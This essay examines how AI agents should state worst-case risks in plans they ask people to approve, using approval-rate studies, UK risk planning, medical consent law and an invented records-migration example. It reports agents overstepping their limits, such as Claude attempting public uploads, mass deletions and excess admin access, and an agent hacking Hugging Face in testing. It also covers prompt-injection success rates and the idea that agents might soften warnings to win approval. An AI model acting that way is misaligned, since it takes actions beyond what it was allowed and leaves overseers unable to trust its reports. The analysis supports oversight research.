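The currency task is the clearest case. The user wanted two transactions, but the agent's plan put both into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one. The plan looked complete because it mentioned everything the user had asked for. Participants could see the flaw only if they knew how the agent turned steps into actions. The researchers had explained this in a tutorial, but even in the groups that could edit the plan, only 10% to 13% of participants got a correct result.

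He and colleagues count trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, which seems too strict. The agent repaid the credit card correctly 78% of the time despite the flaw in its plan, so most people who trusted that plan got what they wanted. For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so an approver can judge a plan correctly and still get a bad outcome.

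Giving people more control helped only sometimes. Their edits slightly improved the plan for the currency exchange but, on average, worsened the three plans that were already sound. In the Japan trip task, letting participants correct the agent at each step raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging afterwards whether the agent had succeeded.

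The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far behind today's, and the money was imaginary. Current agents would write better plans, though people might then be less alert to the occasional bad one. The plans listed only the steps, so the study can't show whether stating what might go wrong would have made people more careful.

### Approval as a habit

Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its permission requests, most of which concern a single command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

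The 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.5% of commands if one in 200 were dangerous. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

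Anthropic used these results to promote auto mode, in which a program checks each command in place of the user. The testers were also working in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose and may have been less careful than usual. But the decline during a session fits the "approval fatigue" that Anthropic had described earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of those it let through and missed the other 110.

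The 39% rejection rate for plans is more encouraging for anyone who wants to show approvers a worst case, since people evidently think harder about a plan than about a single command. But a programmer may reject a plan because she prefers another method, or because reading it reminds her of something she forgot to ask for. The rate doesn't show that users notice danger, and participants in the 2025 experiment mostly didn't notice it.

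Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, unless users choose otherwise. In October the company announced it would extend this to most Claude apps. Auto mode's check is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users will therefore make fewer decisions, and the remaining ones are more likely to matter. Users should also be more willing to read a worst case for one plan a day than for each of a hundred commands.

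### Whether to believe the agent's probability

An approver who receives a probability with the plan still has to decide whether to believe it. An adviser is well calibrated if the events he gives a 20% chance happen about one time in five. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared how confident models were in their answers with how confident readers were in them. People tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanation. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Explanations adjusted to reflect the model's own confidence helped people judge the answers more accurately.

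The participants judged answers to questions, not plans, but the result for length should concern anyone designing a request for approval. A page of careful-sounding risk analysis might make an approver trust a plan more, whatever risks the page describes.

Judging what a plan could do is more like forecasting than answering quiz questions, because nobody knows the outcome yet. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, scores AI models on the probabilities they give for future events. But a model could do well on questions about public events and still misjudge the chance that its own plan will destroy a firm's records, because it would have much less evidence about the plan.

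Small probabilities are especially hard to check. If an agent puts the chance of permanent loss at 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 similar plans would have to finish without a loss before anyone could be 95% confident that the true chance was no higher, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The firm's owner will never see that many plans, but the agent's developer might, so the developer is much better placed to check the agent's small probabilities.

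### When the agent departs from the plan

A probability calculated for a plan also depends on the agent carrying out that plan. Anthropic describes three occasions on which Claude, working inside the company, did something else:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 of the company's computing units and queued deletions that would have wiped out training work in progress on hundreds of chips.
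- Asked to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

The automatic check stopped all three. The agent's fallback would have made the report public, but someone who had approved the upload would probably have thought that, at worst, the report might not arrive.

Anthropic also graded sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% of these sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the share was 2.4%. The share among all sessions is presumably much lower, because the graded sessions had already attracted suspicion. The comparison between the two modes is rough, because an AI model did the grading and people who choose auto mode may do different work from those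 who don't.

CNA notes that in OpenAI's best-known case of 2026, the company disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing. An approver who thought the test was a simulation would hardly have listed a break-in at another company as its worst case. In its October Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule covers only side effects rather than all effects.

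Outsiders can also make an agent depart from the plan by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. OpenAI (2025) listed this danger in an earlier Model Spec, and advised models to ask questions when an action depended on a guess about what the user wanted. Trajectory Labs, a firm paid by Anthropic to compare models, tried 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while about 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check switched on. OpenAI has since updated its check, so the ranking may not last.

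The firm's owner needs to know that the agent might depart from the plan, because a departure can do more harm than anything in the plan. Suppose that if the agent follows the plan, the worst plausible result is a 2% chance of losing two days of orders. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the agent departs from the plan, for instance by deleting old records to make room, and that a departure has a one in five chance of destroying the records for good. The chance of permanent loss is then 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. If the agent reports only the possible loss of two days of orders, she will underestimate the worst that could happen if she approves the plan. UK health officials left a similar gap when they estimated 200 deaths from an emerging disease by assuming that contact tracing would work.

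The agent is not in a good position to estimate that 1%. Claude presumably had not planned to publish the report when it began the upload, so asking it at the start what might go wrong would probably not have produced the right answer. A better estimate would come from developers' records of how often similar agents have departed from similar plans.

### The formats that exist

None of the developers' documents described here appears to include a format for telling an approver how badly a plan could go. The nearest equivalent is software vendors' advice on wording approval requests. PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026) recommends that each request state the record or system affected, its current state, the exact change and the reason for it. It also recommends that a separate program carry out the action, so the agent cannot act before somebody approves.

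Both are sensible suggestions, and the second would stop an agent from skipping the approval. But the format has no line for what could go wrong or whether the change can be undone. The firm's owner would read that the old account is open, that the agent will close it, and that the firm no longer needs it. Even if all of that were true, she wouldn't learn that the account holds the only backup. PromptQL wants a reviewer to be able to approve a proposal "in seconds", which is reasonable for its own example, a new ticket in a project tracker, but far too fast for closing that account.

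## Writing the worst case into a plan that an AI proposes

In an invented example, a medical practice wants to move its patient records to a new supplier. An AI agent proposes to copy them on Friday evening, check them over the weekend and close the old account on Sunday night. The practice manager, who knows little about databases, must accept or refuse the plan. The agent estimates that the move could turn out in four ways.

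| Result | Chance | Cost | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 90% | £0 | £0 |
| A day without records | 9% | £4,000 | £360 |
| A week without records | 0.9% | £25,000 | £225 |
| Permanent loss of the records | 0.1% | £2,000,000 | £2,000 |
| Expected cost | | | £2,585 |

Suppose the agent prepares its warning the way UK officials prepare a scenario, with a plausibility cut-off of 0.5%. It would leave out the permanent loss and present a week without records as the "reasonable worst case". The manager would not learn about the outcome that accounts for 77% of the expected cost. A 0.5% cut-off is realistic, since in 2016 health officials left out a pandemic to which they gave a chance of up to 1 in 200.

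### The notice written badly

The agent might then ask for approval like this:

> The patient records are ready to move to the new system this weekend. In a reasonable worst case, the practice could be without its records for a week. Do you approve the move?

The notice is accurate, but the manager will probably misread it. People tend to overestimate the chance of something that "could" happen, so he may worry too much about a week-long outage, which has less than a 1% chance of happening. He may also assume that nothing worse is possible. He can't tell from the notice that the move will most likely go well, or whether the estimate of a week assumes that somebody at the practice answers the phone on Sunday.

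Each of these gaps has a counterpart in the UK's experience. The reviewers of that experience were writing about governments, so the right-hand column below is inferred from their findings. Nobody has tested the whole set on approvers.

| What went wrong in the UK | What an AI should write in its notice |
|---|---|
| Officials announced 65,000 possible deaths in 2009 without a probability, and in 2020 people forgot that "4,000 a day" assumed no new restrictions | The chance of each result, and what that chance assumes |
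| In February 2020 Cabinet heard how likely the worst case was, but not what experts expected | The most likely result, beside the bad ones |
| Officials let influenza represent every pandemic | A separate line for each bad result that needs a different response |
| Officials mentioned the deadliest pandemic only in a note | What the notice leaves out, and why |
| Ministers kept hearing the name "worst case" as the danger grew | A new figure whenever the evidence changes it |
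| Four governments knew that 80% of people might catch the virus, and did little | A safeguard or a stopping point for each bad result |

### Results that differ in kind

A day and a week without records call for much the same preparations, such as printed appointment lists and paper forms. If the records are permanently lost, those preparations won't recover them, and only a copy made beforehand will. But a copy that takes two days to restore won't get Monday's clinic running. As with national risks, preparing for the worst result doesn't cover the milder ones.

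A British court case shows the opposite mistake, concentrating on the gravest outcome and neglecting a likelier one. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor had not warned a diabetic woman that her baby's shoulders might stick during birth. The chance of that was 9% to 10%, and it would have been an emergency for both mother and baby. The chance of a nerve injury to the baby was about 1 in 500, and that of cerebral palsy or death was much smaller. The lower courts had asked what she would have done if she had known about the tiny risk of a grave injury. The UK Supreme Court said they should have asked what she would have done if she had known about the larger risk that the shoulders would stick.

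The manager needs to know about both kinds of result, because he might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the records but not a 9% chance of a Monday without them in the middle of flu season.

### What to leave out

The agent can't list everything that might go wrong. Doctors face the same difficulty when they advise patients. *Decision making and consent*, guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, says that sharing every possible risk would not be reasonable. But it also asks doctors to usually mention "any risk of serious harm, however unlikely". So a doctor may leave out a small harm because it is unlikely, but should be very reluctant to leave out a grave one.

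The judges in *Montgomery* likewise held that whether a risk matters "cannot be reduced to percentages". The answer also depends on what the harm would do to the patient's life, how much she wants the benefits, and what the alternatives are. A fixed cut-off such as 0.5% leaves out these factors.

A better rule might be for the agent to mention any result that is serious and irreversible, and any that makes up at least a tenth of the expected cost. In the example a tenth is about £259, so the agent would have to mention the permanent loss and the day's outage. It could omit only the week's outage, which adds £225 and is the result it reported under the 0.5% cut-off.

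This rule also has a weakness, because an agent can always imagine something worse. A one in a million chance of a £1 billion disaster would add £1,000 to the expected cost, and a notice full of imagined disasters like this would be useless. The rule could require the agent to give evidence, as with the UK's scenarios, by pointing to a known case or explaining how the harm would happen.

The notice should also distinguish a result the agent judged too unlikely to include from one it did not assess. For example, the agent may not know how often thieves steal records during a move. The GMC asks doctors who can't answer a question to say whether they don't know or nobody can know. That distinction would help the manager too, because he can ask a security expert about theft, but nobody can tell him whether the supplier's network will fail this weekend.

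### When the figures change

Suppose the agent opens a sample of the copied records on Saturday night and finds some unreadable. From earlier moves, it estimates that this happens in half of the moves that end in permanent loss and in 1% of the others, so the finding is 50 times as likely if a permanent loss is coming. The odds of a loss rise from 1:999 to 50:999, a probability of about 4.8%. The permanent loss alone now adds about £95,000 to the expected cost.

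On Friday the manager accepted an expected cost of £2,585. If the agent relies on that approval and carries on, it will repeat the mistake of February 2020, when the government kept treating a disaster as unlikely while evidence of it accumulated. The agent should go back to him with the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change. The Royal Academy of Engineering similarly recommends reviewing national risks when events call for it instead of at fixed intervals, and keeping a clear record of what has changed since the last review.

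The agent should decide in advance what would make it stop. Hallett (2025), in *Core decision-making and political governance*, wants regular reviews of a new disease's characteristics to provide the "key triggers for action" in any future pandemic strategy. For the move, the agent can work out the trigger from the costs. Stopping on Saturday might leave the practice without records on Monday, at a cost of £4,000, but would prevent a £2 million loss if one was coming. Stopping is worthwhile once the chance of a loss passes 0.2%, because 2,000,000 × 0.002 = 4,000. The chance was half that on Friday and about 24 times as high on Saturday night.

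A stopping point is useful only while the practice can still return to its old system, which it can do until the agent closes the old account. Hallett advises governments to act before they have definitive evidence, so that they still have a choice about how to respond. The agent should therefore stop when it finds the unreadable records, without waiting to find out what damaged them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that they care whether they can undo an action and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. It also recommends keeping an agent's limits in force when the agent changes its plan.

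### The notice written well

With these changes, the agent's request might look like this:

> Moving the patient records, Friday 6 pm to Sunday 8 pm
>
> Out of 1,000 moves like this one, the assistant expects about:
>
> - 900 with the records ready on Monday morning
> - 90 with no records on Monday, costing about £4,000. Printing Monday's appointments and allergy notes on Friday would help the practice prepare for this.
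> - 9 with no records for a week, costing about £25,000. The assistant will return to the old system if its checks are not complete by noon on Sunday.
> - 1 in which the practice loses its records for good, costing about £2 million and possibly harming patients. Keeping a separate copy for 30 days costs £300 and cuts this chance to about 1 in 20,000.
>
> The outage figures come from 400 earlier moves. None of those moves lost records for good, so the last figure is a rough estimate and could be several times too low. All the figures assume that someone at the practice answers the phone on Sunday. Nobody has estimated the risk of theft during the move.
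>
> The assistant will ask again before it closes the old account, because it cannot undo that step. It will stop sooner if the chance of permanent loss passes 1 in 500.
>
> You can move and keep the copy (recommended), move without a copy, or stay on the old system, whose supplier will stop fixing faults in March.

The manager can read this in about a minute. The last option is there because refusing also has consequences, and the GMC asks doctors to explain the risks of taking no action along with those of each treatment.

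The notice gives the chance of permanent loss with and without the copy, so the manager can see how much the copy reduces the risk. Ministers apparently had no such comparison for COVID-19 in February 2020. If the copy fails one time in 20, and the practice still loses a week restoring the records when it works, the expected cost falls from £2,585 to about £709, or £1,009 including the £300 for the copy.

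The manager can also make this choice without trusting the figure of 1 in 1,000. The copy is worth £300 as long as the true chance of permanent loss is above about 1 in 6,250, so he should buy it even if the agent's estimate is six times too high. The estimate could also be too low, since 400 moves without a loss are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as about 1 in 130. That is more than seven times the estimate, and he should buy the copy in that case too.

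The decision whether to move at all is more sensitive to the chance of permanent loss. Without a copy, the expected cost would be £785 if that chance were 1 in 10,000, and about £16,000 if it were 1 in 130. OpenAI lists expressing uncertainty among the ways a model can reduce the harm from its mistakes, and here the uncertainty about the chance of permanent loss matters more than everything known about the outages.

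### One approver and a thousand practices

Officials give each risk in the UK's national register a single worst case partly so that the many planners who use the register can compare risks. The manager is making one decision about one plan and has nothing to compare, so this reason for giving a single worst case doesn't apply to him.

Medical consent is a closer comparison, because a patient also makes one decision on the advice of someone who knows more. But the patient bears the result herself, whereas the manager accepts a risk for several thousand patients whom nobody has asked. In *Montgomery*, the judges said that a patient may choose not to hear about the risks of her treatment. The case for letting a manager tell the agent to leave out the risks seems weaker, because other people's records are at stake. However, OpenAI now lets users waive its rule about side effects.

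The developer's position is different again. Suppose 1,000 practices move their records in the same way, and their results are independent. The chance of at least one permanent loss is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Each manager could reasonably consider a loss very unlikely, but the developer should expect one. If every move depends on the same software, there might instead be a 0.1% chance that a single fault makes all 1,000 practices lose their records together. The average would still be one loss per 1,000 moves, but the developer would risk a £2 billion disaster.

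An agent that leaves out risks below 0.5% misleads all 1,000 managers in the same way, whereas a consultant who forgets to mention a risk misleads one client. The developer is also the only one who can learn from the results. After 1,000 moves it should have seen about 90 one-day outages, and 150 would show that the 9% figure was too low. It would learn about permanent loss much more slowly. Even if the chance is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 practices loses its records, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the agent had exaggerated the risk.

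### An AI that warns about its own plan

UK departments have to defend their scenarios to outside reviewers, but when an agent writes the warning for its own plan, no outside reviewer checks it. If the developer trains the agent to finish tasks and counts a rejected plan as a failure, the agent may learn to soften its warnings so that people approve its plans. There is no evidence here that any current system has learned this, but a developer would find it hard to notice, because a softened warning can still be accurate in every word.

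The agent may also fail to act on what it knows about risk. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) describes this problem. In its tests, an agent should tell the user about the risk and ask permission before taking a risky step, and graders consider both how likely and how severe the harm would be. A developer therefore shouldn't be reassured when an agent correctly says that deleting the only copy of some records is dangerous. The developer needs to watch what the agent does when the deletion is one step in a long job.

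The GMC asks doctors to tell patients about any conflict of interest and about their right to a second opinion, and to be aware that their own preferences may affect the language they use. For the agent, a second opinion could come from a separate system that sees the plan but gains nothing from its approval. A second system built on the same model might miss the same problems, so for something as valuable as patient records the practice might also pay a person to check. The developer could supply the probabilities from its records.

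### Whether more warnings would do harm

One objection to a fuller notice is that people who see the words "loses its records for good" will refuse plans they ought to accept. Similarly, the doctor in *Montgomery* didn't mention the risk because most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The judges rejected this reason and said that a doctor who prefers one treatment should explain why, after making sure that the patient understands the arguments for and against each option. The agent can do the same through the recommendation in the fuller notice.

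Some refusals are also correct. Suppose the new system is worth £2,000 to the practice. If the manager leaves out the permanent loss, the expected cost is only £585 and the move looks worthwhile. If he includes it, the expected cost is £2,585 and he should refuse, unless he keeps the copy, which lowers the expected cost to £1,009 and makes the move worthwhile again. These figures may understate the case for caution, because a practice that would go bankrupt if it lost £2 million has good reason to pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

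If the new system were worth £50,000, though, a manager who refused it out of fear would be making an expensive mistake. The 1 in 1,000 risk may frighten him more than it should, however the agent words it. The reason to tell him anyway is that he can then ask questions about the risk, and the answers matter to patients.

Habitual approval is a more serious danger. Agents already ask for permission so often that people approve almost everything. The judges in *Montgomery* warned against "bombarding" patients with technical information and routinely asking for their signature. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. User approval played a part in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the requests were uninformative, typically because they showed a command without its effect on the files. The researchers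 conclude that too many uninformative requests lead people to approve everything automatically.

Those reports can't show how often better requests would have prevented the damage, since nobody files a report when an approval goes well. But they suggest that the number of requests and their content are both problems. A longer notice for every action would make the first problem worse. The agent should send the full notice only for plans that include an irreversible step or could cost more than an amount the manager has set, and do routine work without asking. The move might involve hundreds of commands, but the manager would see one notice on Friday and a short request on Sunday before the old account closes.

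We don't know whether managers would read those notices. A fair test has to count the good plans people refuse as well as the bad ones they accept. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, some legitimate and some unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces showed the same facts, one in order of time and the other by consequence, so the researchers could separate the effect of the arrangement from that of the information. Twelve decisions are too few to show the decline in vigilance that Anthropic saw over longer sessions.

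A manager who receives three full notices a year will probably read them, but one who receives three a day may not. The copy of the records protects the practice whether or not the manager reads the notices. Developers should make such safeguards the default, and use the notice to tell managers what they would lose by switching them off.
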